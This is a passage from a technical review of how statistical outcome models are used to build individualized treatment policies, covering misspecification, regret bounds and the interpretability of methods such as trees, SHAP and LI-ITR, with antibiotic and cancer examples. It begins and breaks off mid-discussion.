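A linear policy can be easy to read and still choose badly, even when a better linear policy exists, because of how analysts fit the outcome models. Least squares, the standard method for linear models, minimizes the average squared prediction error across all patients in the data. But a policy's choice between two drugs of equal cost depends only on the sign of the treatment contrast, that is, on which drug has the higher predicted outcome.

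Suppose that, for some kind of patient, drug A works 70% of the time and drug B 60%. A model that predicts 90% for A and 80% for B is off by 20 points on each but still picks the right drug. Least squares favors a model that predicts 64% for A and 66% for B, because it is off by only 6 points on each, even though it picks the wrong drug. Logistic regression, which Boominathan and colleagues used, measures error differently but also favors more accurate predictions.

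If the model class contains the true relationship, then with enough data, predicting outcomes accurately no longer conflicts with choosing the right treatment, because the most accurate model is the true one. A misspecified model must make errors somewhere, and least squares minimizes their average squared size regardless of whether they change anyone's treatment.

### An example with an exact answer

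Qian and Murphy constructed a case small enough to solve by hand. A patient has one feature X, spread evenly between −1 and 1. There are two treatments, A = 1 and A = −1, and a coin flip decides which one each patient gets. The average outcome is

Q(X, A) = (X − 1/3)² × A

A square is never negative, so A = 1 is at least as good as A = −1 for every patient, and the best policy gives it to everyone. Its value is the average of (X − 1/3)²:

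½ ∫ from −1 to 1 of (x − 1/3)² dx = 4/9 ≈ 0.444

A linear model with terms for X, A and their product fits a separate straight line for each treatment. Models in this class can produce the policy "give everyone A = 1", which is the best possible policy.

Only the terms containing A matter here. Because A² = 1, least squares chooses the line θ₃ + θ₄X that comes closest on average to (X − 1/3)² = X² − 2X/3 + 1/9. The last two terms are already linear. X² is symmetric around 0, so its best straight-line fit between −1 and 1 is flat, at its average of 1/3. Adding these terms gives a fitted model of (4/9 − 2X/3) × A.

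| X | True average outcome under A = 1 | Fitted prediction under A = 1 | Recommended treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1.78 | 1.11 | A = 1 |
| −1/3 | 0.44 | 0.67 | A = 1 |
| 1/3 | 0 | 0.22 | A = 1 |
| 2/3 | 0.11 | 0 | tie |
| 1 | 0.44 | −0.22 | A = −1 |

The fitted line crosses zero at X = 2/3, so the policy withholds A = 1 from everyone above that point, which is one patient in six. The line is off by 0.67 at both ends of the range, but the error changes the treatment only at the right end. The large benefits on the left make the line slope downward, which leads the policy to choose the wrong treatment for patients on the right.

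Each wrongly treated patient gets −(X − 1/3)² instead of (X − 1/3)², a loss of twice that amount. The regret is therefore

½ ∫ from 2/3 to 1 of 2(x − 1/3)² dx = [(2/3)³ − (1/3)³] / 3 = 7/81

and the value falls from 36/81 to 29/81, or about 0.358. That is almost a fifth of the achievable value. More patients would not help, since this is the line that least squares approaches as the data grow without limit.

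Leaving X out of the model improves the policy but makes the predictions worse. If the analyst fits only θ × A, the best θ is 4/9. Because this is positive, the policy gives everyone A = 1 and has no regret. However, the model's average squared error exceeds that of the true model by 32/135 (0.237), compared with 4/45 (0.089) for the line that includes X.

Moving the cut-off would also repair the policy. The fitted line never falls below −2/9, so a rule that gives A = 1 whenever the line is above −0.25 treats everybody correctly. *Regret in Treatment Choice when Welfare Varies with an Uncertain Event* (2025) finds that a cut-off that is optimal for a correctly specified model may be suboptimal for a misspecified one. This is one reason to choose cut-offs by testing them on held-out patients, as Boominathan and colleagues did. Doing so can correct some of a model's errors, but a single cut-off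 per drug cannot fix errors that go in different directions for different patients.

### How prediction error limits regret

The example does not mean that accuracy is useless. Write L(Q) for the average squared prediction error of a model Q, and L(Q₀) for that of the true model, which still has some error because outcomes are partly random. If every option had a probability of at least 1/S of being given to every kind of patient, then

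V(d₀) − V(d) ≤ 2 × S^(1/2) × [L(Q) − L(Q₀)]^(1/2)

where d₀ is the best policy and d is the one derived from Q. Qian and Murphy credit this bound to earlier work by Murphy. If a model's excess prediction error shrinks to zero, so does the regret of its policy. S is there because a rarely used option contributes little to the average error, so a model can be badly wrong about it and still look accurate. With two treatments assigned by coin flip, S is 2. Levofloxacin made up 3.3% of prescriptions in the Boston data, so an analyst who had only the outcomes of the drugs patients took would face an S of at least 30.

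The bound can be very loose. For the fitted line above, it gives 2 × √2 × √0.089 ≈ 0.84, about ten times the actual regret of 0.086. The worst policy in that example, which gives everyone A = −1, has a regret of 0.89, so the bound rules out almost nothing. For the cruder model, the bound is 1.38, although the actual regret is zero. Regret can't be used to bound prediction error in turn, because many models lead to the same policy and most of them predict badly.

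Qian and Murphy tighten the bound in two ways. First, they replace the error of the whole model with the error of its treatment-effect term, which is what remains of Q after subtracting the patient's average over the treatments:

T(X, A) = Q(X, A) − E[Q(X, A) | X]

A model can predict outcomes poorly overall and still give a good policy if its treatment-effect term is nearly right. The expected outcome, Q₀, is often very complex even when the treatment effect is simple. Mo and Liu (2021), in *Efficient Learning of Optimal Individualized Treatment Rules*, give a similar bound for any number of treatments, in which the regret is at most twice the average absolute error in the treatment-effect term, taken for whichever option has the largest error.

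The other improvement uses a margin condition, which limits how many patients have a best and a second-best treatment that are almost, but not exactly, equally good. A small prediction error can flip the choice only for patients who are close to a tie, and they lose little from the wrong choice. If such patients are also rare, the regret must be even smaller. The condition requires that the share of patients whose gap between the two treatments is above zero but at most ε be no more than C × ε^α, and it changes the exponent in the bound from ½ to (1 + α)/(2 + α). The condition always holds with α = 0, which leaves the exponent at ½, and α = 1 raises it to ⅔. If every patient's gap exceeds some fixed amount, the regret is at most proportional to the excess error, so cutting that error to a hundredth cuts the bound to a hundredth, whereas the original bound would fall only to a tenth.

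### When the prognostic part is wrong

In a randomized trial, an analyst can almost ignore errors in the prognostic part. Both treatment groups contain the same mix of patients, so with enough data, the straight lines fitted to the two groups miss a curved prognostic part in the same way, and subtracting one line from the other cancels these errors. However, the treatment effect estimate is noisier. In an example from Mo and Liu, the outcome rises with the distance of X from zero, but the analyst's model contains only a straight line through the origin. The estimated treatment effect is still right on average. But if the outcome rises by 2 for each unit of distance, and X and the random noise both have variance 1, the estimate has five times the variance it would have with a correct model, so the analyst needs five times as many patients for the same precision.

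In ordinary records, an outcome model's errors may not cancel when the two treatments are compared, because doctors give them to different kinds of patients. Wang and Tom simulated HIV care with two successive decisions, in which doctors more often treated patients with low CD4 counts (a measure of immune function). The true treatment contrast was linear, and the best rule at the second decision was to treat anyone with a count below 360. The analyst's model wrongly assumed that the prognostic part was also linear, and its estimated cut-off averaged 319 with both 500 and 1,000 patients. A method that modelled only the contrast and also used the probability of treatment gave an average cut-off of 359.

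Even so, the linear outcome models recommended the right treatment at that decision for about 95% of test patients. The mistakes were mostly for patients with counts between 319 and 360, who were near the true boundary, where the choice of treatment made little difference. Biased coefficients can lead to wrong recommendations, but how much harm they do depends on how many patients lie between the true boundary and the estimated one, and how much the choice matters for them. In Qian and Murphy's example, by contrast, the treatments' expected outcomes were far from equal for the wrongly treated patients.

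### Accuracy scores and policy quality

For yes-or-no outcomes, researchers usually report a model's AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). For a model of one antibiotic, the AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen patient whose infection responds to the drug gets a higher prediction than a randomly chosen patient whose infection resists it. An AUC of 1 means perfect ranking, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

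AUC measures how well a model ranks patients given the same drug, but a policy has to compare drugs for the same patient. Subtracting ten points from every nitrofurantoin prediction does not change the AUC, because the ranking of patients stays the same. But at w = 0.85, the invented patient with original predictions of 0.81 for nitrofurantoin and 0.96 for ciprofloxacin would switch to ciprofloxacin. Conversely, a model that predicts the same success rate for every patient on a given drug has an AUC of 0.5, but its policy can be perfect if one drug is best for everybody.

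*One Curve, Different Weights* (2026) explains that AUC is an average over possible cut-offs, weighted by where the model's own scores lie. One model can therefore have a higher AUC than another because it ranks patients better in a range where the ranking wouldn't change any decision. If a hospital counts nitrofurantoin as effective when the model's score is above 0.80, the ranking of patients between 0.90 and 0.99 doesn't affect that judgement. *Deployment of AI-Assisted Interventions* (2026) likewise finds that choosing a model by squared error or AUC alone is suboptimal when the aim is to make an intervention as effective as possible.

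*From algorithms to action* (2022) describes another problem, which arises with ordinary records. Analysts check an outcome model on patients whom doctors treated in the usual way, but a new policy would give the drugs to different people, so a model that is accurate under the old assignments may not be accurate under the new ones. The Boston data avoid this problem because their laboratory results are complete.

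*Causal Machine Learning Methods for Estimating Personalised Treatment Effects* (Chen, Aebersold and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 methods on real patients from the International Stroke Trial and the Chinese Acute Stroke Trial, two large trials that together randomized about 40,000 people to early aspirin or no aspirin. For most methods, the predictions of death or dependency were similar on training and test data, but the estimated effects of aspirin on individual patients did not generalize to the test data. With a separate logistic regression for each treatment group, patients predicted to be harmed by aspirin did worse on it in the training data but not in the test data. Random forests and boosted trees showed a stronger pattern in the training data, which also disappeared in the test data.

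One possible reason is that aspirin's effect varies little between stroke patients, which would have left the models little variation to detect. Even then, a doctor who followed the policies because the models predicted outcomes well would have withheld aspirin from some patients based only on noise.

An alternative is to choose between models by the estimated value of their policies. *A comparison of methods for model selection when estimating individual treatment effects* (2018) lists this option and notes that it is justified when only the treatment decision matters. Estimated value is the right target, but it is noisy in small samples, and many different models tie because they give exactly the same recommendations. When Qian and Murphy used estimated value to set the strength of a lasso penalty, several settings tied for first place in around 97% of their simulated data sets. They broke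 ties by taking the rule with the fewest variables and then, if necessary, the lowest prediction error. In a simulation with a misspecified treatment effect, their method beat both ordinary least squares and separately fitted lassos in about 46% of data sets with 32 patients and 67% of those with 128.

### Too few patients for a flexible model

So far, a richer model class seems to be the remedy for misspecification. Logan, Sparapani and colleagues (2017), in *Decision making and uncertainty quantification for individualized treatments*, draw this conclusion from the Qian and Murphy bound and use a sum of many small regression trees. In simulations with 500 training patients, their policies ranked at or near the top in every scenario. They were compared with methods including random forests, boosting and direct methods, but not with a plain linear outcome model, so the simulations do not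 show whether a simple model would have done as well.

A more flexible model can predict worse when there are few patients. A fitted model's excess prediction error is the sum of approximation error, which comes from the limits of the model class, and estimation error, which comes from having a finite number of patients. As a rule of thumb, each coefficient in a least-squares model adds estimation error equal to the noise variance divided by the number of patients. In Qian and Murphy's example, the linear model has four coefficients and an approximation error of 4/45. Adding X² for each treatment makes six coefficients and removes the approximation error. With a noise variance of 1, the larger model should predict better from about 23 patients on. With a noise variance of 100, it would need about 2,250. Medical outcomes are often noisy compared with the differences between treatments, so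 a larger model can need many patients before it predicts better than a simple one.

The relevant sample size is the number of patients per treatment, which can be small for a rarely used drug. Even so, *Estimating Individual Treatment Effects using Non-Parametric Regression Models* (2020) suggests separate models when the treatment effect is likely to be complex. Separate models may also smooth the data by the wrong amount. *On Weighted Orthogonal Learners for Heterogeneous Treatment Effects* (2023) explains that each model balances bias against variance for its own outcome, which may not be the right balance for the difference between two outcomes.

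Nie and Wager described this failure for pairs of lassos, and flexible models can fail this way too. *Causal machine learning for heterogeneous treatment effects* (2024) simulates 2,000 patients for whom the treatment has no effect. The outcome depends on one feature in a complicated way, and patients with high values of that feature usually get the treatment, while those with low values usually do not. Each model flattens the curve too much where it has few patients. Because the two models do this in different places, subtracting one model's predictions from the other's produces a false treatment effect.

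A linear model can also be too flexible if it has many features. Qian and Murphy analysed 656 patients from a trial of treatments for chronic depression, which compared the drug nefazodone, a form of psychotherapy and the combination of both. On average the combination did significantly better than either treatment alone. Starting from the same 50 features, three ways of fitting linear models gave these policies:

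| Fitting method | Features used | Combination | Nefazodone | Psychotherapy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One lasso for all patients, tuned by estimated value | 0 | 656 | 0 | 0 |
| Separate lasso for each treatment | 29 | 614 | 42 | 0 |
| Ordinary least squares | 50 | 429 | 145 | 82 |

Ordinary least squares estimated 153 coefficients from 656 people, and its policy would have moved a third of them off the treatment that did best overall. Much of that switching is probably due to noise, although the best policy for these patients is unknown. The separate lassos kept 29 features because each one selects features that predict the outcome, including those that have no bearing on the choice of treatment.

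In a second simulation by Wang and Tom, with three successive decisions, the better method changed as the amount of data increased. The best rules for the first two decisions were box-shaped ("treat if both test results are above certain levels"), which suits trees, and the best rule for the third had a straight boundary. The table gives the share of test patients for whom each method got all three decisions right.

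| Training patients | Linear outcome models | Trees |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 36.7% | 22.3% |
| 200 | 45.7% | 38.0% |
| 500 | 55.6% | 62.1% |
| 1,000 | 60.6% | 69.1% |

With 100 or 200 patients, the misspecified linear models chose treatments better than the trees did. The two methods differ in more than functional form, though, because these trees estimate the treatment contrast directly instead of modeling each treatment's outcome.

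When a simple model is correct, fitting it and then choosing treatments from its predictions is hard to beat. Hu, Kallus and Mao (2020), in *Fast Rates for Contextual Linear Optimization*, consider a case in which the right policy is a single cut-off at zero. Putting the cut-off at θ gives a regret of θ²/2, because a small shift affects few patients and harms each of them only slightly. Least squares estimates the cut-off with variance σ²/n, where σ² is the noise variance and n the number of patients, so the expected regret is σ²/(2n) and doubling the data halves it. In their simulations, the regret of a direct search for the best cut-off fell by only about 37% with each doubling. Least squares uses the size of the outcomes, while the direct search gives the same score to any two cut-offs that lie between the same pair of neighbouring patients. Hu and colleagues add that direct methods have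 the advantage for simple models that are bound to be misspecified.

### Treatments in sequence

Some misspecification is unavoidable when doctors make several decisions in a row. Q-learning works backwards, so the model for an earlier decision must predict how the patient will do if she gets the best treatment later. This requires taking a maximum over the later treatment options. Wang and Tom show that this maximum makes the relationship at the earlier decision highly nonlinear, even if the relationship at the last decision is exactly linear.

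Suppose a second treatment changes a patient's outcome by L points, where L is a test result that arrives just before the decision. The doctor gives the treatment only if L is positive, so the option of using it is worth L or zero, whichever is larger. L is equally likely to be one point above or one point below an earlier test result. If the earlier result was −2, the option is worth nothing, because L will be −3 or −1. If it was 0, the option is worth 0.5 on average, and if it was 2, the option is worth 2 on average. A straight line through the values at −2 and 2 would give 1 at 0, twice the correct value.

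In the HIV simulation, the linear models' average estimate of the cut-off for the first decision was 199, while the true cut-off was 250. Part of that error came from the second-stage model, whose predictions served as the outcomes for the first-stage model. Interactive Q-learning, a method by Laber and colleagues, reduces the problem by modelling the distribution of the later treatment contrast and computing the average of the maximum from it, so no linear model has to fit the bend that the maximum creates.

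## Why is a policy built on flexible outcome models hard to inspect?

The indirect approach recommends a treatment by comparing predictions, so a reader has to understand every outcome model and work out where their predictions cross. Amram and colleagues give this as the reason regress-and-compare policies are difficult to interpret. Linear models are an exception, because a reader can subtract one model's coefficients from another's. Most other models can't be compared this simply, including some that are very easy to read on their own.

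### Small trees, many cells

Suppose each first-line drug has a small, invented decision tree. The nitrofurantoin tree splits patients by whether an earlier infection resisted nitrofurantoin and by whether they took it in the past 90 days. Its four end points predict success rates of 0.91, 0.83, 0.74 and 0.62. The tree for trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole (TMP-SMX) uses the same two facts about its own drug and predicts 0.86, 0.78, 0.66 and 0.45. Comparing the two trees gives this policy:

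| | TMP-SMX 0.86 | TMP-SMX 0.78 | TMP-SMX 0.66 | TMP-SMX 0.45 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nitrofurantoin 0.91 | nitrofurantoin | nitrofurantoin | nitrofurantoin | nitrofurantoin |
| Nitrofurantoin 0.83 | TMP-SMX | nitrofurantoin | nitrofurantoin | nitrofurantoin |
| Nitrofurantoin 0.74 | TMP-SMX | TMP-SMX | nitrofurantoin | nitrofurantoin |
| Nitrofurantoin 0.62 | TMP-SMX | TMP-SMX | TMP-SMX | nitrofurantoin |

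A doctor can read either tree in a few seconds, but neither tree alone shows who gets TMP-SMX. To see that, she needs the whole table, in which six of the 16 cells assign TMP-SMX. If new data raised the 0.78 in the TMP-SMX tree to 0.84, the women in that column with a prediction of 0.83 for nitrofurantoin would switch to TMP-SMX, even though the nitrofurantoin tree had not changed.

Two trees with four leaves each can produce 16 cells if they use different features, and five can produce 4^5 = 1,024. One tree for each of the 13 antibiotics that Howard, Green and colleagues considered could produce 67 million. The Boston data contain 15,806 specimens, so nearly all of those cells would be empty, and nobody could check their recommendations against a laboratory result.

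These are upper limits, since trees that share features produce fewer cells. A short description of the policy may also exist, because neighbouring cells often lead to the same drug. Nobody can read that description off the outcome trees, but fitting a policy tree is one way to search for it.

### Hundreds of trees, or none

More flexible models have no single coefficient that shows how a feature affects the prediction, so a reader can't see how even one drug's predictions are made. A random forest averages the predictions of hundreds of trees, each fitted to a random sample of the patients. Boosting adds up small trees, each fitted to the errors left by the earlier ones. A neural network passes the features through layers of weighted sums and nonlinear functions.

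Bassan, Amir and colleagues (2025), in *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?*, count a model as interpretable if a computer can produce explanations of its decisions efficiently. One such explanation is the smallest set of features that would have to change to reverse a decision. A computer can find this set quickly for a single decision tree, but for a collection of trees that vote, the problem is NP-complete, so no known algorithm solves every case quickly.

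Using fewer trees helps, but shrinking them does not, because the problem stays hard even when every tree has a small fixed size. The running time of the algorithms Bassan and colleagues describe grows like the number of leaves per tree raised to the power of the number of trees, which is also the cell count. Five trees with four leaves each give 1,024 combinations, while a hundred such trees give about 10^60.

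These results concern the worst case, so a particular forest may be easier to explain. Bassan and colleagues also show that even two linear classifiers that vote are hard to explain. That result does not apply to a policy that subtracts one linear score from another, because the difference is a single linear score.

### What a clinician can still see

Opaque outcome models do not make everything about a policy opaque. A clinician might want to inspect three different things:

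| What to inspect | Example | With opaque models |
|---|---|---|
| The decision logic | Choose the cheapest drug whose prediction reaches its threshold | Visible |
| The predictions for one patient | Nitrofurantoin 0.81, ciprofloxacin 0.96 | Visible |
| The reasons for the predictions | Why is it 0.81 for nitrofurantoin and not 0.90? | Lost |

A thresholding rule is as easy to state with a neural network as with a linear model, and a hospital committee can debate the thresholds without knowing how the network works. But the rule is defined on predictions, so it does not show which kinds of women will get ciprofloxacin.

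A hospital can also check the predictions across many patients. Among women with a prediction near 0.81 for nitrofurantoin, the drug should work in about 81%. A close match is reassuring about the group but cannot confirm the figure for one woman. It also does not show that the predicted difference between two drugs is right, as the aspirin models in the stroke trials illustrate.

A doctor who doubts a prediction needs the reasons for it, and several methods try to recover them from a fitted model.

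### Attributing the contrast to features

A feature attribution divides a prediction among the patient's features. The best-known method, SHAP, uses Shapley values from game theory. To score a feature, it fixes some of the other features at the patient's values, averages the prediction over the population's values for the rest, and measures how much the prediction changes when that feature is fixed too. The score is a weighted average of these changes over all subsets of the other features. The scores add up to the patient's prediction minus the average prediction.

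For a policy, the quantity to explain is the treatment contrast. Here are invented attributions for one woman:

| | Nitrofurantoin | TMP-SMX | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average prediction | 0.89 | 0.80 | +0.09 |
| Three infections in the past year | −0.12 | −0.12 | 0 |
| Earlier infection resisted nitrofurantoin | −0.15 | −0.02 | −0.13 |
| All other features | +0.02 | +0.01 | +0.01 |
| Prediction for this woman | 0.64 | 0.67 | −0.03 |

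The number of infections matters most for the TMP-SMX prediction but doesn't affect the choice of drug, much as equal coefficients cancel in a linear policy. Attributions have one advantage over the coefficients of logistic models because they can be in probabilities instead of log-odds, so they remain valid when drugs carry different penalties. The penalty for a second-line drug is the same for every patient and changes only the first row.

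Attributions explain why a patient's contrast differs from the average contrast, which may not be why she gets the drug. *Variable importance measures for heterogeneous treatment effects* (2022) points out that a treatment may benefit everyone, but by very different amounts. The best policy is then to treat everyone, so no feature affects the recommendation, however large its attribution.

An attribution on the contrast can also leave out features an analyst had to adjust for. *ConfoundingSHAP* (2026) simulates a feature that influences both who gets treated and how patients fare, but not how much the treatment helps. This feature cancels out of the contrast and can get almost no attribution, although omitting it from the models would bias the estimated effect. A short list of attributions therefore doesn't show which features the models need.

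In *Benchmarking Heterogeneous Treatment Effect Models through the Lens of Interpretability*, Crabbé, Curth and colleagues (2022) tested whether attributions on the contrast identify the features that change the treatment effect. They took real features from four data sets and simulated the treatments and outcomes, so they knew which features changed the effect and which were only prognostic. They trained several kinds of neural network and measured how much of the attribution went to the features that changed the effect.

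When treatment effects were weak compared with prognostic effects, which is thought to be common in practice, much of the attribution went to prognostic features rather than to those that modify the treatment effect. Nonlinear outcomes made this worse, as did treatment assignment that depended on patients' features, especially when the patients likely to benefit most were also the most likely to be treated. The fitted contrasts themselves contained prognostic features that should have cancelled out, so the attribution method was not necessarily the source of the error.

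Separate networks for each treatment did about as well on this test as networks that estimate the contrast directly. A single network with the treatment as one of its inputs did worst, even though its effect estimates had the smallest error when the true effects were weak. Crabbé and colleagues explain that any method that predicts effects near zero will have a small error in that case.

For a simple enough model of the contrast, nobody has to approximate the attributions. *B-SLIM* (2026) uses a linear model with products of pairs of features, and the attribution for feature j has an exact formula:

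φ_j = β_j x_j + ½ × the sum, over other features k, of β_jk × (x_j x_k − E[x_j x_k])

In this formula, each x is the feature's value minus its average. A feature's attribution is its own linear effect plus half of every interaction it takes part in, so a reader can check the attribution with a calculator.

### A linear rule for each patient

Another approach is to approximate the opaque model with a linear one that holds only near a particular patient. The standard method, LIME, creates artificial patients by randomly changing the real patient's features, gets the model's predictions for them, and fits a linear model to those predictions, giving more weight to the patients most similar to the real one. Because LIME changes each feature separately, it can create impossible patients. In the antibiotic data, it could produce a woman with a resistant infection in the past 90 days but none in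 the past 180.

*Locally Interpretable Individualized Treatment Rules for Black-Box Decision Models* (Khadem Charvadeh, Panageas and Chen, 2026) adapts this idea to treatment policies. The motivating example is tamoxifen, a breast cancer drug that the body has to convert into its active form. An earlier study cited in the paper found that deaths from breast cancer were more common among women who convert the drug either poorly or unusually fast. No single straight line can describe this U-shaped pattern, but a separate line on each side can.

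Their method, LI-ITR, has four steps:

1. Train a flexible model that predicts the outcome from the patient's features and treatment.
2. Create artificial patients similar to the real one. A variational autoencoder, a neural network that compresses the features into a few underlying variables and reconstructs them, makes this more realistic. The method adds noise to the compressed variables, so the reconstructed features keep their usual correlations. A coin flip assigns each artificial patient a treatment.
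3. Get the flexible model's predictions for these artificial patients.
4. Fit several linear models to the predictions, along with a second network that assigns each artificial patient to one of them. The real patient's own features determine which linear model applies to her.

The chosen linear model has the form

predicted outcome = β₁ · H₀ + (β₂ · H₁) × T

where T is 1 for one treatment and 0 for the other, H₀ contains the prognostic features, and H₁ contains the features that may change the treatment effect. When larger outcomes are better, the method recommends T = 1 if β₂ · H₁ is positive. The clinician reads β₂, which describes the contrast directly. Several linear models are available because even a small neighbourhood may contain patients for whom a feature works in opposite directions.

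In the simulations, the true contrast was linear within each of four regions, with different coefficients in each. Another version added a quadratic term, which the local linear models could not represent exactly. The performance measure was the share of test patients who got their best treatment after the models were trained on 2,000 patients. LI-ITR and LIME used 100,000 artificial patients. The causal forest estimates the contrast directly with many trees.

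| Method | Linear within regions | With a quadratic term |
|---|---|---|
| Flexible model alone | 98.9% | 98.6% |
| LI-ITR | 99.4% | 98.5% |
| Causal forest | 97.1% | 98.3% |
| LIME | 87.8% | 95.0% |
| Q-learning | 83.6% | 93.7% |

LI-ITR performed almost as well as the flexible model it approximated, but the simulation was built from a few linear pieces, which is exactly the form the method fits. With the quadratic term, LI-ITR's lead over Q-learning shrank from 16 percentage points to 5. Its treatment coefficients were also far closer to the true values than LIME's, with average biases of about 0.1 or less, compared with 0.5 to 1.5. But the standard deviation of one coefficient reached 0.47, so the coefficients that a particular patient's doctor sees may be far from the true values.

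### Was flexible prediction needed for the breast cancer patients?

Khadem Charvadeh and colleagues applied LI-ITR to 1,819 women with breast cancer, of whom 445 took tamoxifen and 1,374 an aromatase inhibitor. They wanted to choose the drug that would raise AST, an enzyme that signals liver damage, the least over the first 4 to 12 weeks. On test patients, a neural network explained 91% of the variation in AST changes and a linear model 78%. The researchers conclude that flexible modelling was necessary.

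This comparison is weak evidence about treatment choice, because it tests how well the models predict the outcome, not the difference in outcome between the two drugs. The outcome was the change in AST after treatment, and AST before treatment was one of the inputs. A woman who starts with a very high value will probably see it fall on either drug. Extreme cases can also dominate such a measure. AST fell by 731 units in one woman, and given the reported standard deviation of 22.6, she alone accounts for more than half of the variation among all 1,819 women. If she was one of the test patients, the two percentages may largely reflect how well each model predicted her change in AST.

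The estimated values of the policies do not settle the matter either. For 454 test patients, they were as follows, with more negative numbers being better:

| Policy | Women recommended an aromatase inhibitor | Estimated average change in AST |
|---|---|---|
| LI-ITR | 28 | −2.92 |
| Neural network alone | 30 | −2.80 |
| Causal forest | 0 | −2.73 |
| LIME | 30 | −2.41 |
| Q-learning | 85 | −2.20 |

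The causal forest assigned tamoxifen to every patient. That policy needs no explanation, and its score was within 0.19 units of LI-ITR's. The difference comes entirely from the 28 women for whom the two policies recommend different treatments, and the paper reports no confidence intervals. LI-ITR also scored better than the network it imitates, but this is more likely to be noise than a real improvement.

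LI-ITR's predictions differed from the network's by 0.17 units on average, compared with 0.54 for LIME. These differences again measure agreement on predicted outcomes. If most of a prediction is prognostic, a local model can match it closely and still misstate the small part that determines the treatment.

In the local model for one woman, laboratory values such as bilirubin and creatinine dominated the estimated effect of tamoxifen. In the model for another, race and marital status had larger coefficients, and the coefficient for creatinine had the opposite sign. A clinician could reasonably object to marital status affecting the choice of a cancer drug, and she might never have noticed it without the local model. But what she learned about creatinine from the first woman would mislead her about the second. For these patients alone, the whole policy consists of 454 such lists of coefficients.

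### Why one explanation says little about the next patient

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) prove in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* that this limit is general. Suppose a doctor knows only that a model belongs to some class of functions. The model's prediction for one patient rules out every function that gives a different prediction, and an explanation rules out more. Günther and colleagues call the explanation informative only if the remaining functions are less complex as a set, meaning less able to fit random labels.

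An explanation that gives a model's prediction for a patient and its slope in every direction at that point identifies a linear model completely. If the function can have tiny wiggles around the straight line, the slope at one point may reflect only a wiggle. Any function that matches the prediction can be bent very close to the patient until its slope there matches too, without changing its values for the other patients in a sample. The slope therefore rules out almost none of the functions that match the prediction. Similar results hold for SHAP on decision trees of unlimited depth, although SHAP is informative on shallow trees.

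Real outcome models may be smoother than the worst function in their class, but someone has to show it. Günther and colleagues suggest that developers either state how quickly the model's output can change as its inputs change, or give explanations that hold throughout a region around the patient. LI-ITR partly does the second, because one can measure how well its linear model fits the artificial patients nearby, but the doctor still knows nothing about what the policy does outside that neighbourhood.

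### One curve per feature

Some models are more flexible than a linear model but still allow a simple comparison. An additive model gives each feature its own curve and adds up the results:

f_a(x) = c_a + g_a1(x_1) + g_a2(x_2) + …

Subtracting drug b's model from drug a's gives one difference curve per feature, g_a1 − g_b1 and so on, so the contrast is additive too. A reader can study each curve separately instead of examining every combination of features. With a curve for age, the policy can give the youngest and oldest patients one drug and everyone in between another, which linear models cannot do. If the curves are on the log-odds scale, they fully describe the choice only when the drugs cost the same, as with logistic regression.

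A model that fits a separate curve for each feature cannot represent interactions between features. If recent treatment with a drug matters only for women with an earlier resistant infection, two separate curves cannot capture that. Analysts can add surfaces for pairs of features, but 20 features already make 190 pairs.

The curves may also be less trustworthy than they look. Zhang, Martinelli and John (2025), in *Challenges in interpretability of additive models*, explain that different sets of curves can give the same predictions. For example, raising one curve by 5 and lowering another by 5 leaves every prediction unchanged. Centring every curve at zero fixes this, but correlated features are harder to deal with. In one of the paper's examples, the outcome depends directly on features 1, 5 and 6, and feature 5 is the square of feature 3 plus a little noise. A model with features 1, 5 and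 6 had a typical error of 0.528. Replacing feature 5 with feature 3 raised the error only to 0.539, but anyone looking at the new curves would conclude that feature 3 matters rather than feature 5.

When two features are correlated, the nitrofurantoin model may assign an effect to one and the TMP-SMX model may assign the same effect to the other. The policy's contrast between the drugs then contains two curves that nearly cancel for most patients, and a doctor would see two reasons for choosing a drug where there are none. Zhang, Martinelli and John favour showing experts several models that predict about equally well, so that they can at least see which curves are arbitrary.

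### Labelling the splits of a forest

When a tree estimates a treatment effect from ordinary records, it may split on a feature because the effect differs between the two resulting groups, or because doctors treated those groups differently and the split removes confounding. Only a difference in effect is a reason to give patients different drugs. Amram and colleagues similarly criticize trees that estimate outcomes and choose treatments at the same time, because a reader cannot tell which splits belong to the policy.

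In *Splitting the Difference*, Ihlo and Behr (2026) propose an interpretable causal forest that labels each split. They illustrate it with six patients on whom the treatment has no effect. Three have an outcome of 0.5 and three have 1.5. Two of the three treated patients have the better outcome, compared with one of the three untreated patients, so comparing the average outcomes of treated and untreated patients shows a false benefit of 1/3. Feature 1 separates the patients exactly by outcome, while Feature 2 separates two patients from the other four.

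For each possible split, the method calculates a heterogeneity score, which grows with the difference between the estimated effects in the two new groups, and a bias score, which grows with the change in the overall estimated effect:

| Split | Estimated effects in the two groups | Heterogeneity score | Bias score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 | 0 and 0 | 0 | 0.111 |
| Feature 2 | 0.5 and 0 | 0.056 | 0 |

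An ordinary causal forest chooses splits only by heterogeneity, so it splits on feature 2 and finds an effect that does not exist. Ihlo and Behr's method uses whichever score is highest, so it splits on feature 1, labels the split as bias correction and correctly estimates no effect in either group. It then recalculates both scores on held-out patients, because splits near the top of a tree may still contain confounding that later splits remove.

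In simulations with up to 50 features, the method almost perfectly separated the features that changed the treatment effect from the rest, and competing forests did worse in most settings. Its effect estimates were competitive with theirs but not always more accurate. CausalPFN, an opaque method that is not based on trees, was more accurate than all the forests in most of the benchmark comparisons that Ihlo and Behr cite. Their theory covers a single feature with a step-shaped effect and unlimited data, and they have not proved that the forest's estimates converge to the truth.

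They also analysed 1,566 smokers and estimated that quitting added 3.2 kg on average. Starting weight ranked first among the features that changed the effect, and age ranked first as a confounder. Separate rankings are more useful than one list that mixes the two roles, but they do not show whether heavier people gain more or less, or at what weight a recommendation would change, because that information is spread over all the trees in the forest. The method also compares only two treatments, so applying it to every pair of the four antibiotics would take six forests. Separating the two roles would add little there, because the complete laboratory results leave no confounding to correct.

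## Can a linear policy do well where linear outcome models do badly?

A linear policy needs a linear score for each drug, but the scores do not have to predict the outcome. Zhao, Laber and colleagues (2019) point out in *Efficient augmentation and relaxation learning for individualized treatment rules using observational data* that outcome models of the wrong linear form may never lead to the best linear policy, however many patients the data contain. This happens in Qian and Murphy's example, where one patient in six would miss the better treatment if the fitted line were followed. An analyst who wants a readable policy can avoid the problem by assuming that only the treatment contrast is linear, or by training the scores directly on how well patients would fare under the policy.

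### Modelling only the contrast

Suppose there are two options, and let A be 1 for patients who received the treatment and 0 for the others. A contrast model has the form

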